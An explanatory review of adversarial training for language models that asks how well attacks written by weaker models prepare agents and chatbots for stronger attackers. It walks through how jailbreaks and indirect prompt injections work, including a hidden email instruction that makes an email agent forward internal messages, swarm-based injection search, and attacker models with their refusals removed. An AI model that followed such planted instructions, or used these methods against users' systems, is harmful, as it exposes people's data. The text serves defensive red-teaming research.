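# Weaker Models as Attackers: How Far Model-Written Attacks Can Train AI Systems to Resist Stronger Ones

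## What adversarial training needs from its attacks

Adversarial training is a way to make an AI system harder to subvert. A developer collects inputs that make the system misbehave, then trains it until it behaves properly on them. Attacking a system on purpose to find such failures before others do is called red-teaming. Human testers used to do most of this work, but AI models now write a large share of the attacks. These models are often older, smaller or less capable than the attackers the finished system will face. How far their attacks can prepare a system for stronger ones depends on what the training needs from them.

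A company might give its staff an email agent, a language model that can read a mailbox and send messages. A user could try to jailbreak the agent, which means getting a model to give help that it should refuse, for example by presenting a request for a phishing campaign as fiction. An outsider could also attack the agent through the mail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models describes an outsider who sends an email with hidden text telling the agent to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, sends the messages as though the user had asked it to. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material that an agent reads redirect it from the user's task. The outsider doesn't have to target a particular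 person, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

Jailbreaks and injections call for different responses. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of hardening agents against injections, points out that a model facing a jailbreak need only refuse. An agent facing an injection has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the rest of the mailbox to finish the summary. If it stops work at the first odd-looking email, it prevents the theft but leaves the user without the summary.

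To harden the email agent (the defender), the developer has a model or person (the attacker) write attacks against it in a sandbox of simulated mailboxes. A judge, which may be another model or a simple program, decides whether each attack succeeded. The developer adds the successful attacks to a training set and adjusts the agent's weights until it completes the user's task despite them.

### The objective and its substitute

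Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the aim its standard mathematical form. They were working on image classifiers, but the form is general:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

x is an ordinary input drawn from the data D, and y is the correct response to it. The attacker adds a change δ from a set S of allowed changes. L is the loss, which is higher when the model with weights θ does worse. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging allowed attack on each input, the expectation averages this loss over inputs, and the outer minimum is the lowest average that any choice of weights can achieve. For the email agent, x is the mailbox and the user's request, and δ is the planted text. A value close to zero would amount to a guarantee, since a model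 that does well against the worst allowed attack does well against all of them.

The guarantee covers only what S contains. For images, S is usually a small numerical range around each pixel. Text has no such simple boundary, so developers write rules instead. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to write attacks. The researchers let it alter a single tool response or a set of unprivileged files, and used automatic checks to discard anything a realistic outsider could not have done.

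Nobody can compute the inner maximum for an agent. The possible emails are far too many to list, and an agent alternates between writing text and calling tools, so the gradient methods that work on images do not directly apply. The developer therefore puts samples in place of the worst case. Write G for the attack generator and J for the judge, with J = 1 when the judge counts an attack as successful. Training then minimises something closer to this:

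$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim G(\cdot\mid x)}\left[L(\theta,\,x+a,\,y)\ \middle|\ J=1\right]$$

The objective is now an average over the attacks that G writes and J accepts, instead of a maximum over all allowed attacks. The average can fall almost to zero while the maximum stays high, and a weaker generator can fail to close that gap in three ways.

A weaker attacker may be unable to write some attacks. Wallace and colleagues describe an intricate injection in which a search result imitates the defender's reasoning, so that the defender treats planted conclusions as its own. If the attacker cannot write such an injection, the training set will not include it, no matter how many samples the developer draws.

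The generator may also write some attacks too rarely. Suppose it produces a certain kind of attack once in 100,000 samples and the developer draws 10,000. The chance of seeing even one is about 10%, and one example among thousands will hardly change the weights. Drawing more samples helps with this problem, but not when the generator can't write the attack at all. Rewarding the generator for successful attacks can worsen the shortage by causing mode collapse, where it settles on a few strategies and repeats them in new wording. An attack that is rare in samples from G may still be common in real use, because an outsider who finds that it works will send it every time.

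Or the judge may mislabel what the generator writes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the arithmetic. If a share α of attacks truly succeeds, the share that the judge reports will on average be

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the fraction of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the fraction of failures that it wrongly passes. Take an attacker that truly succeeds 1% of the time and a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%. The judge reports 2.9%, and about two thirds of the "successful attacks" that reach the training set are duds. Errors in the other direction throw away attacks that work. The effect on comparisons can be just as bad: in an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fall to half of all attacks, the judge is 80% accurate on both, and the measured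 rates come out at 46% and 60%.

Some attacks are easier to score than others. A program can check whether an email agent sent the forbidden message, but deciding whether a jailbroken model's answer was really harmful takes judgement, and a weak model may get it wrong. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, on 7,826 harmful requests, using hundreds of thousands of automated attempts and an independent second judgement of every apparent success.

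### Why developers use weaker attackers anyway

Low cost is a large part of what adversarial training needs from its attacks. Skilled people are expensive, and Wallace and colleagues observe that collections of attacks from people, prompted models and real incidents are all limited in size, so a model trained on them soon overfits to their patterns. Automated search can find strong attacks one at a time, but according to He and colleagues, two leading search methods need up to hundreds of trial runs per task, plus calls to a helper model that rewrites the attack and another that scores it. That is manageable for a test set, but they call it impractical for a training set that needs thousands of attacks. They instead use an attacker that learns once and then writes attacks in bulk. Using a cheap model as the attacker lowers the cost further.

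Refusals also push people toward weaker attackers. Developers train their best models to decline harmful requests, and a request to write an attack on another system can look harmful. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues used an internal "helpful-only" model, one without the usual training to refuse, as the attacker. People outside the company that built a model can seldom get such a version of it, so they must use whatever capable model will comply.

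Timing also limits which attackers can be used in training. A new model can't attack anything until it exists, and by then much of its own training is over. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI spent six months training progressively stronger attackers and used them to train each successive production model since GPT-5.2, so each model could train only against the attackers built by then. In work by He and colleagues, the attacker and defender start from the same base model, so they begin with equal capability and no stronger outside model is needed. Neither approach gives the defender practice against models that appear after its release, and it may stay in service for months as they do.

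### Counting successes

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which it works. A case is a goal, such as stealing the messages from one particular mailbox, and the attacker may have one attempt at it or many. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, write ASR@1 for the rate with a single attempt per case. With k attempts the case counts as broken if any of them succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

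$$\text{ASR@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

At p = 1% and k = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. By this estimate, an email agent that resists 99 of every 100 injections is more likely than not to follow at least one if an attacker sends 100 emails.

An ASR therefore means little without the number of attempts used to get it. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, an early open model, in which one method scored 89% and the other 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 responses to choose from on each request, while the other had only one. If each response had a 1% chance of success, 392 independent tries would produce at least one success 98% of the time, so the comparison did not show which method was better.

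But the formula can be badly wrong, because real attempts are not independent. Cases differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks always succeed on one mailbox in a hundred and never on the other 99. The average success rate per attempt is 1%, so the formula predicts that a hundred attempts on each mailbox would compromise about 63 of them, but only one is compromised. Attempts on the same case also tend to resemble each other, so if one fails, its near-copies probably will too. The formula can also give too low an estimate when an attacker learns from its failures and improves over time.

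Published results clearly show that hard cases and repetition reduce the gain from extra attempts. Anthropic reports a test in which an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 5, with its reasoning mode on and no extra safeguards, 0.3% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, the attacker would be expected to succeed at least once in about 18 of the 40 scenarios, but it did so in only 7. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, let through 17.8% of single attempts in a test with a graphical interface, according to VentureBeat. With independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would exceed 98% within 20 attempts, but the measured rate was only 78.6% by the 200th.

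Feng and colleagues model this by letting each case have its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters α and β (this α has nothing to do with the judge's). For large N they derive

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The share of unbroken cases shrinks as a power of N, much more slowly than the exponential decline under independence. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values they use in a simulation, single attempts succeed 9% of the time and a hundred attempts break a little under three quarters of cases, where the simple formula would predict practically all. From 100 attempts per case their method predicted the rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

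How quickly an attacker's success rate rises with repeated attempts matters as well as its success rate on the first attempt (ASR@1). Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes random surface changes to a request did worse on one attempt than a language model trained to write attacks, but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. So an attacker that looks weak on single attempts can be the more dangerous one over many, and a developer who ranks attackers by ASR@1 may pick the wrong one.

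It also matters whether the attacks can change. An attacker replays a static attack exactly as it was written, but revises an adaptive attack in response to how the target behaves. (He and colleagues note that machine-learning papers also call an attacker "adaptive" for merely knowing what defence is in place.) Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security, since a model may handle familiar patterns but fail on new ones.

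Even an adaptive test depends on the strength of its attacker. Gray Swan, the security company that built the attacker in Anthropic's coding test, later made a stronger version by training it longer on more varied attacks. On the same 40 scenarios, again with 200 attempts each, the success rate against Sonnet 5 rose from 0.3% of attempts to 19.5%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 7 to 36. Both versions had trained on the scenarios in the test, an advantage that real attackers rarely have, and Anthropic treats the result as a stress test. But the defender was the same model both times, and the older attacker had made it look far safer. The figures don't show how much of the difference arose because the older attacker couldn't write the successful attacks, and how much because it wrote them only rarely.

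### The precedent in image classifiers

Researchers on image classifiers met the problem of the weak training attack years before anyone hardened a language model. An adversarial example, in their field, is an image with changes too small to matter to a person that nonetheless makes a network misread it. The first known method of finding such images was a slow search, too expensive to run throughout training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a cheap replacement. It computes once, for every pixel, which direction of change would raise the network's loss, and moves every pixel a fixed small amount ε that way:

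$$x^{\text{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

One such step made their network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits. Training the network on these images, with new ones computed against it as it learned, cut the error rate to 17.9%.

That looked like a defence. Mądry and colleagues tested it with an iterative attack, which takes a small step, recomputes the direction, steps again, and pulls the image back whenever it strays outside the allowed range. Their figures for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, give accuracy under each kind of attack:

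| Network and training | Clean images | One-step attack | Iterative attack, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, one-step training | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Wider network, one-step training | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wider network, iterative training | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The networks trained on the one-step attack were more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, which is suspicious. Mądry and colleagues explain that one step produces such a restricted set of changes that the network can learn to recognise them and infer the right label from the change itself. The network had learned nothing useful against other attacks. Training on the iterative attack gave real but partial resistance. It somewhat lowered accuracy on clean images, which was 95.2% for the wider network with ordinary training. It also required a large network, because small ones sometimes learned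 nothing and gave every image the same label.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found a subtler failure in networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A network can lower its loss on one-step attacks by becoming robust, or by bending its loss surface so sharply around each training image that a single gradient points in a useless direction and the attack misses. The second outcome, called gradient masking, in effect weakens the attacks the network trains on. Training rewards both outcomes equally because the loss depends only on the attack's result.

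Their error rates support this. One-step training cut a network's error under the one-step attack from 69.6% to 26.6%. Adding a small random step before the attack, enough to escape the bent region, raised the error back to 64.8%. When the one-step attack was computed on a different, undefended network and then used on the trained one, the error was 36.3%, higher than when the same attack used the trained network's own gradients.

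Tramèr and colleagues' remedy was to generate some of the training attacks on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network being trained could not distort. The highest error rate under attacks transferred from networks not used in training fell from 40.8% to 33.4%. They credit most of the gain to separating the attacks from the network being trained, and only a little to the greater variety of attacks. The trained networks remained vulnerable to iterative attacks by anyone who could read their weights.

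Gradient masking in the strict sense is a smaller worry for an email agent that trains on text from a frozen attacker, because the attacker is separate from the agent. But the agent could still learn to recognise only a narrow set of attacks, and a stronger training attack doesn't remove that risk. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, cites later work in which even training on iterative attacks protected mainly against the types of attack used in training.

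Tramèr and colleagues also proved a conditional guarantee for their method. If a network resists the fixed attackers it trained on, its error against a future attacker is bounded, provided that the future attacker is not "much stronger" on average than those used in training. The theorem concerns attacks transferred between image classifiers and doesn't directly apply to language models. However, a developer who trains on a weaker model's attacks risks violating the same condition. For language models, researchers have begun to measure the difference in strength as a capability gap, the difference in general ability between attacker and target.

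## Choosing the attacking model: capability relative to the target

The capability gap between attacker and target strongly predicts whether a jailbreak will work. Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured this on more than 500 attacker-target pairs across model families and sizes. They first trained the 22 attackers not to refuse, so that a capable model would not score badly merely for declining to take part. The attackers used four methods in which a model imitates a human red-teamer. They had up to 25 attempts to elicit each of 50 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard set of requests that models should refuse.

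Averaged across targets, attack success rose almost in a straight line with the attacker's capability, measured by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from mathematics to law. Against a particular target the change was more abrupt, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Both findings can hold because targets differ in capability. If each target has an S-shaped curve that is steep at a different attacker score, the average of many such curves will be close to a straight line.

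A single attacker-target pair gives only a rough measurement. With 50 behaviours, a measured success rate of 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the evidence comes from the trend across hundreds of pairs.

### The capability-gap curve

Equal steps in an exam score are not equally large steps in ability. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 removes a fifth of a model's errors, while going from 0.85 to 0.95 removes two thirds of them. The capability gap δ therefore compares the logits of the two scores, which stretch the scale near its ends. With s_a for the attacker's MMLU-Pro score and s_t for the target's,

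$$\delta=\ln\frac{s_a}{1-s_a}-\ln\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}$$

The gap is zero when the attacker and target are equally capable and negative when the target is more capable. For example, a target that scores 0.80 has a logit of 1.39. An attacker that scores 0.40 has a logit of −0.41, so the gap is −1.79. An attacker that scores 0.62 has a logit of 0.49, so the gap is −0.90, about half as large.

A logistic curve turns the gap into a predicted success rate:

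$$\text{ASR}(\delta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\delta)}}$$

Here a fixes the success rate at equal capability, and b is the slope, which fixes how fast the rate changes as the gap grows. Both come from fitting the curve to measured results. To see how much depends on the slope, suppose for illustration that an equally capable attacker succeeds on 60% of requests within 25 attempts:

| Illustrative slope b | Equal capability (δ = 0) | Attacker at 0.62 (δ = −0.90) | Attacker at 0.40 (δ = −1.79) |
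|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 38% | 20% |
| 2 | 60% | 20% | 4% |

With the gentler slope, the weakest attacker still breaks one request in five, so a developer could collect plenty of successful attacks by running it for longer. With the steeper slope, it breaks one in twenty-five and would supply few examples, probably only for the requests that were easiest to break.

The curve also depends on the number of attempts. A curve fitted to single attempts would lie much lower than one fitted to 25, so a developer can't apply the predicted rates to a different number of attempts.

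### What exam scores leave out

Four early models from Meta's open Llama family do not fit the pattern that Panfilov and colleagues found. A curve based on general ability does not account for how thoroughly a developer trained a model to resist attacks, which can differ greatly between equally capable models.

A public contest in which people attacked AI agents gave similar results. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured successful injections as a share of all contestants' chats with each model. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models resisted better, with attack success rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. Across families, though, the researchers concluded that a model's family and training recipe mattered more than its raw capability. A gap in exam scores is therefore a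 better guide to resistance within one developer's range of models than between developers.

An attacker's average exam score is also a crude measure of its skill at attacking. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlated with performance on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, probably because their four methods work by persuasion. To persuade a target, an attacker has to guess what the target will find acceptable and choose a pretext to match, which depends more on psychology than on chemistry. The correlation doesn't prove this explanation, since models that do well in one subject usually do well in others. Even so, the finding led Panfilov and colleagues to urge developers to measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are.

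Their forecast for human attackers needs more caution. To place people on the curve, they assumed an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898. Against a future target that scores 0.95, people would then have a gap of −0.77. If they had assumed a score of 0.80, the gap would have been −1.56, and at 0.95 there would have been no gap. Nobody knows which score best represents a skilled red-teamer, who can consult other people, use software and spend days on one target. The curve implies that people will have less success as models overtake them, but the timing depends heavily on the assumed score.

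### Removing refusals does not make a good attacker

The attacking models used to produce the curve had their refusals removed, but they were only prompted to attack, not trained to. The curve therefore shows what a general-purpose model can do when it doesn't refuse, which may be far less than it could do with training.

A capable model can be a poor attacker if it refuses to write attacks. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how models' safeguards hold up over long conversations, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. A comparison that used it unaltered would have measured its safety training more than its skill. *ADVERSA* instead fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on examples of attacks, which took about ten hours on a single data-centre chip. Even then, the attacker sometimes refused or drifted from its goal. It had learned from single messages, but the study used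 it in conversations of up to ten rounds.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) tested whether being willing to attack is enough to make a model a good attacker. Several models attacked GPT-4.1 in conversations of up to five turns for each HarmBench request. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, succeeded on 60% of the requests, and a version with its refusals removed succeeded on 55%. A copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests succeeded on only 11.5%, and on 35.5% when it followed an established method of gradual escalation. A model with half as many parameters as Qwen2.5-14B, trained by reinforcement learning to attack, succeeded on 84.5%.

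So refusals were not what limited Qwen2.5-14B. They did matter for Qwen3.5-9B, a model that reasons before it answers. In its ordinary form, it had almost no success with single messages because it often identified the task as adversarial and censored its output. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that removing refusals is necessary but not sufficient, at least for the fairly small models they tested. However, their figures for Qwen2.5-14B suggest that it isn't always necessary.

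This makes the curve a less reliable guide to choosing an attacker for training. The trained 7-billion-parameter model did far better against GPT-4.1 than the fine-tuned GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o is more capable in general. A developer who compares candidates only by prompting them may reject one that would be much stronger after training.

### Attackers and targets in 2026

Panfilov and colleagues studied jailbreaks, using models that are now old. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran a similar comparison for indirect prompt injection on current models. They built 100 simulated tasks in which an agent uses software tools for a user. In each task, the attacker could plant text in the result of the agent's last tool call and had to make the agent call an unrelated tool.

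The unrelated call was usually harmless. In one scenario, an agent booking a tutoring session ends up recording someone's blood pressure. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals because an agent that follows a planted instruction may still refuse an obviously malicious action. With harmless goals, the test measures whether the agent keeps to the user's instructions, separately from what it knows about security. Attacks with these goals may also be easier than attacks with goals such as theft, so the success rates are not estimates of real-world harm.

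For every scenario the attacker ran as a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams. Each agent could test 20 injections, for a total of 320, and saw how the target had responded. The agents shared notes and could look up the best attempts so far. Each team also received an attack strategy from a library that the researchers had built up in earlier runs against an older Gemini model. The Gemini models ran without the external filters that normally protect them. The share of scenarios broken within 150 attempts was as follows:

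| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94% | 93% | 97% | 99% |

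Gemini 4 Argon, the most capable attacker, did best against every target, with an average success rate of 76.9%. The trend among the three Flash models is much weaker. Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash both averaged 57.9%, and 3.8 Flash averaged 61.3%. Differences of a few points are within the noise, since Kurakin and colleagues report two success rates for Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking 3.6 Flash, 89% and 83%. These results are good evidence that a large step up in capability makes a better attacker, but they are too noisy to rank models of similar capability.

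The capability gap between attacker and target would not predict these results well by itself. The gap is zero when a model attacks itself, yet the success rate is 83% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 18% for 3.7 Flash, 27% for 3.8 Flash and 13% for Argon. The three open-weight models at the bottom of the table do well on standard capability tests, but every attacker succeeded against them in more than 90% of scenarios. As with the early Llama models, the targets' capability alone gave them little protection.

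The most important results for training are the three zeros against Argon. Each Flash attacker, one step behind Argon in capability, made 150 attempts at each of 100 scenarios, or 15,000 attempts, and none succeeded. A developer who collected only successful attacks would have nothing to train on. The developer might also conclude that Argon was safe, even though Argon broke 13 of the scenarios within 150 attempts and 34 within 320 when it attacked itself.

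Information can make up some of this shortfall. Seeing the target's private reasoning, which a developer can do and an outsider usually can't, raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate against Argon from zero to 8% within 150 attempts. Against a copy of itself, Flash broke 9% of scenarios within 150 attempts with an empty strategy library and 27% with the prepared one. Argon hardly needed the prepared library against the same target, breaking 65% of scenarios without it and 66% with it. A library that started empty and grew with each success during the test raised Argon's rate to 95%, but Flash's to only 39%. Capable attackers apparently make better use of what they find, so this kind of help can widen the gap between strong and weak attackers.

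Kurakin and colleagues read the attackers' records to see what set Argon apart. Argon checked the shared results more often and moved more quickly to promising strategies. It was also better at making the unwanted tool call look like a step the user's task required, and at wording the injection to avoid suspicion. Only this last skill closely resembles the persuasion used in jailbreaks.

Skill in other areas of hacking may help predict how well a model writes injections. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, Argon scored 87.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 22.3%, the highest and lowest of five attackers. The order of the others roughly matched their success as injectors, but GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Kimi K3 32.2% even though they were about equally good at attacking. Five models are too few to show whether hacking skill predicts attack success better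 than social science skill does. The best predictor may well differ between injections and jailbreaks, and a developer could choose an attacker for a particular system by testing each candidate on a small sample of cases.

### How the judge affects the comparison

A judge can affect an attacker's measured value in two ways. It may give the attacker feedback during an attack on which attempts came closest to succeeding, and poor feedback makes the attacker weaker. Its scoring afterwards also determines which attempts count as successes, so errors at that stage make the measurement wrong.

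The effect on measurement follows from the formula for judge error given earlier. If two attackers truly succeed at rates α₁ and α₂, and the judge makes the same kinds of mistake with both, the measured difference is

$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)$$

If a judge correctly counts 90% of real successes but also counts 10% of failures as successes, a true difference of 40 points between two attackers' success rates shrinks to 32. The attackers stay in the right order, but capability looks less important than it is. The order can change if the judge makes more mistakes with one attacker than with the other. That could easily happen with jailbreaks, because weaker attackers may draw long, detailed answers that have drifted off the original request, and a judge that doesn't check for this may count them as successes.

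Bullwinkel and colleagues took several precautions. Their judge, GPT-4.1, gave substantial credit only to answers that were on topic and also either harmful or detailed. Some attackers tended to answer the harmful request themselves instead of getting the target to do so, and simple automatic checks set one part of the reward to zero when that happened. For the final scores, they used a different judge, a classifier built for HarmBench. An attacker trained against one judge can learn to exploit that judge's mistakes, which a second judge may not share.

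Kurakin and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing goals that a program could check. An attack counted only if the agent called the right tool with all the right argument names, exact numbers, and text that matched almost perfectly. A language model judge's bias therefore can't explain the advantage of the strongest attacker in their grid. However, the method suits only goals whose success a program can check this clearly. For jailbreaks, a developer choosing between attackers should rescore at least a sample of the successes with a second judge and look closely at any case where the ranking changes.

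### Successful attacks as training data

A more successful attacker does not necessarily produce better training data. Training needs attacks that help the defender resist other attacks too, but an attacker could achieve a high success rate by repeating a single trick. He et al. found that training on attacks from a more successful attacker often left the defender more vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks.

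The model that attacks are developed against also matters. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured how often injections that worked on one web-browsing agent also worked on others. On average, other models fell for the injection in 82.5% of the tasks where GPT-5 did, compared with 39.1% of the tasks where DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model, did. Some of this gap is expected, because a robust model fails mainly on the cases that are easiest for the attacker, and other models will fail on those too. Still, the result suggests that attacks collected against a weak model include many that a stronger one would already resist.

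An older experiment on reading comprehension found that questions written to fool a weaker model can still help train a stronger one. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked people to write questions about short passages until a model got one wrong. They did this with three models of increasing strength, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, and collected 10,000 training questions against each. They then trained RoBERTa, the strongest, on each set separately. The question writers came from the same pool of online workers throughout, so the experiment varied the strength of the target model but not that of the attacker.

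The scores below are F1 scores, which measure how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each is an average over ten training runs.

| RoBERTa's 10,000 training questions | Ordinary test questions | Questions that fooled BiDAF | Questions that fooled BERT | Questions that fooled RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
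| Written to fool BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Written to fool BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

On the hardest questions, training against RoBERTa's own failures raised the score by 18.9 points, and training against the failures of BiDAF, the weakest model, raised it by 17.8. BiDAF's data thus gave about 94% of the benefit, and the 1.1-point difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. BiDAF's data also reduced performance on ordinary questions much less.

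Bartolo and colleagues found that the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of the ordinary questions, but for only 8% of those written to fool BiDAF. To beat even a weak model, people had to write questions that called for paraphrase, comparison or outside knowledge, and RoBERTa also needed training on these. The questions written against BiDAF included more comparisons than the other adversarial sets, so writing against the weaker model produced at least one kind of difficult question more often than writing against the stronger ones.

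The advantage of the stronger model's data grew when Bartolo and colleagues added the full set of nearly 88,000 ordinary questions to the training. RoBERTa's score on the hardest questions rose from 26.7 to 42.4 with BiDAF's data and to 45.9 with its own, so BiDAF's data gave about 82% of the benefit of RoBERTa's. This setup is closer to how a developer would train a real system, since adding ordinary data also removed the loss on ordinary questions. Using all three adversarial sets together gave the best score, 52.7, but required three times as much adversarial data. Non-experts scored 73.7 on the same questions, so much of the difficulty remained.

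The result is encouraging for developers who have only old attacks, but it carries over to security imperfectly. The test questions were fixed, and nobody searched for new ones that the retrained model would get wrong, as a real attacker would. The writers were also people, who could draw on their full range of ideas even when the model they were targeting was weak. A weak model writing attacks has a narrower range, and changing its target can't make it produce attacks beyond its ability.

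A closer test would train identical defenders against attackers that differed only in capability. Bullwinkel and colleagues came close to this by training two copies of Qwen2.5-7B as defenders, one against an attacker of the same size and the other against a 14-billion-parameter attacker from the same family. Both attackers had already been trained to attack with reinforcement learning, and they kept training alongside the defenders. The first four results columns show the share of fixed test prompts that drew harmful content from the defender. The last two show the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that it agreed to answer.

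| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Trained against the 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Trained against the 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

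The larger attacker produced the more robust defender on all four tests, but not all the differences are meaningful. In a separate set of three runs of the same method, each from a random starting point, the standard deviation was 5.4 points for the WildJailbreak rate and 5.8 for the DAN rate. The 10.5-point difference on WildJailbreak therefore suggests a real effect, but the 1.7-point difference on DAN could easily be chance. On WildGuardTest, training against the smaller attacker had already achieved nearly all the possible improvement.

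Part of the gain also came from over-refusal. The defender trained against the larger attacker failed to answer 11.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, compared with 4.4% for the other defender, and a model that refuses more requests of every kind will also refuse more attacks. Separating better judgement from greater caution would require comparing the defenders at the same rate of over-refusal, perhaps by giving more weight to harmless requests when training against the stronger attacker.

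There is a plausible reason why a stronger attacker should help beyond this. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a form of reinforcement learning that makes several attempts at the same goal and compares their rewards. The weight it gives to attempt i is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

where r_i is the reward for that attempt, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the defender turns away every attack equally well, all the rewards are the same, every weight is zero and the defender learns nothing from that goal. A weak attacker soon leaves it in this position. When Bullwinkel and colleagues started the attacker without its earlier practice, the average WildJailbreak success rate after training was 32.1% instead of 21.8%, although results without the practice varied widely between runs. Wallace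 and colleagues likewise argue that an improving attacker supplies progressively harder training data.

Other choices mattered more than the attacker's size in these results. AdvGame, an earlier method that trains attacker and defender together in a different way, used an attacker with only 7 billion parameters. Its defender, also a Qwen2.5-7B, let through 8.5% of WildJailbreak attacks and 10.3% of DAN attacks, less than half the rates of the defender that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained against the larger attacker. It answered more of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak (94.4%) but fewer of those in XSTest (81.2%). Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that their defender did poorly on DAN because their attackers had settled on a narrow set of pretexts, a problem that the larger attacker did not fix.

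## Getting stronger attacks from a weaker model

A developer who has only a weak attacker can still get strong attacks from it. The model can try many times on each case and build on whatever comes closest. The developer can also train it by rewarding attacks that work, or show it attacks that people have already found. Repeated attempts and training both need an occasional success or near miss to build on, and a small model may never get one against a well-defended target.

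### Searching for one attack at a time

The simplest search is repeated sampling. The developer asks the attacker for many attacks on the same case, tries them all and keeps any that work. Each attempt starts from scratch, so if each succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1/p attempts on average, or 20 at 5% and 1,000 at 0.1%. In *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, wrote ten injections for each of the 560 cases in AgentDyn, a set of simulated shopping, coding and everyday tasks. None of the 5,600 attempts worked against OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna.

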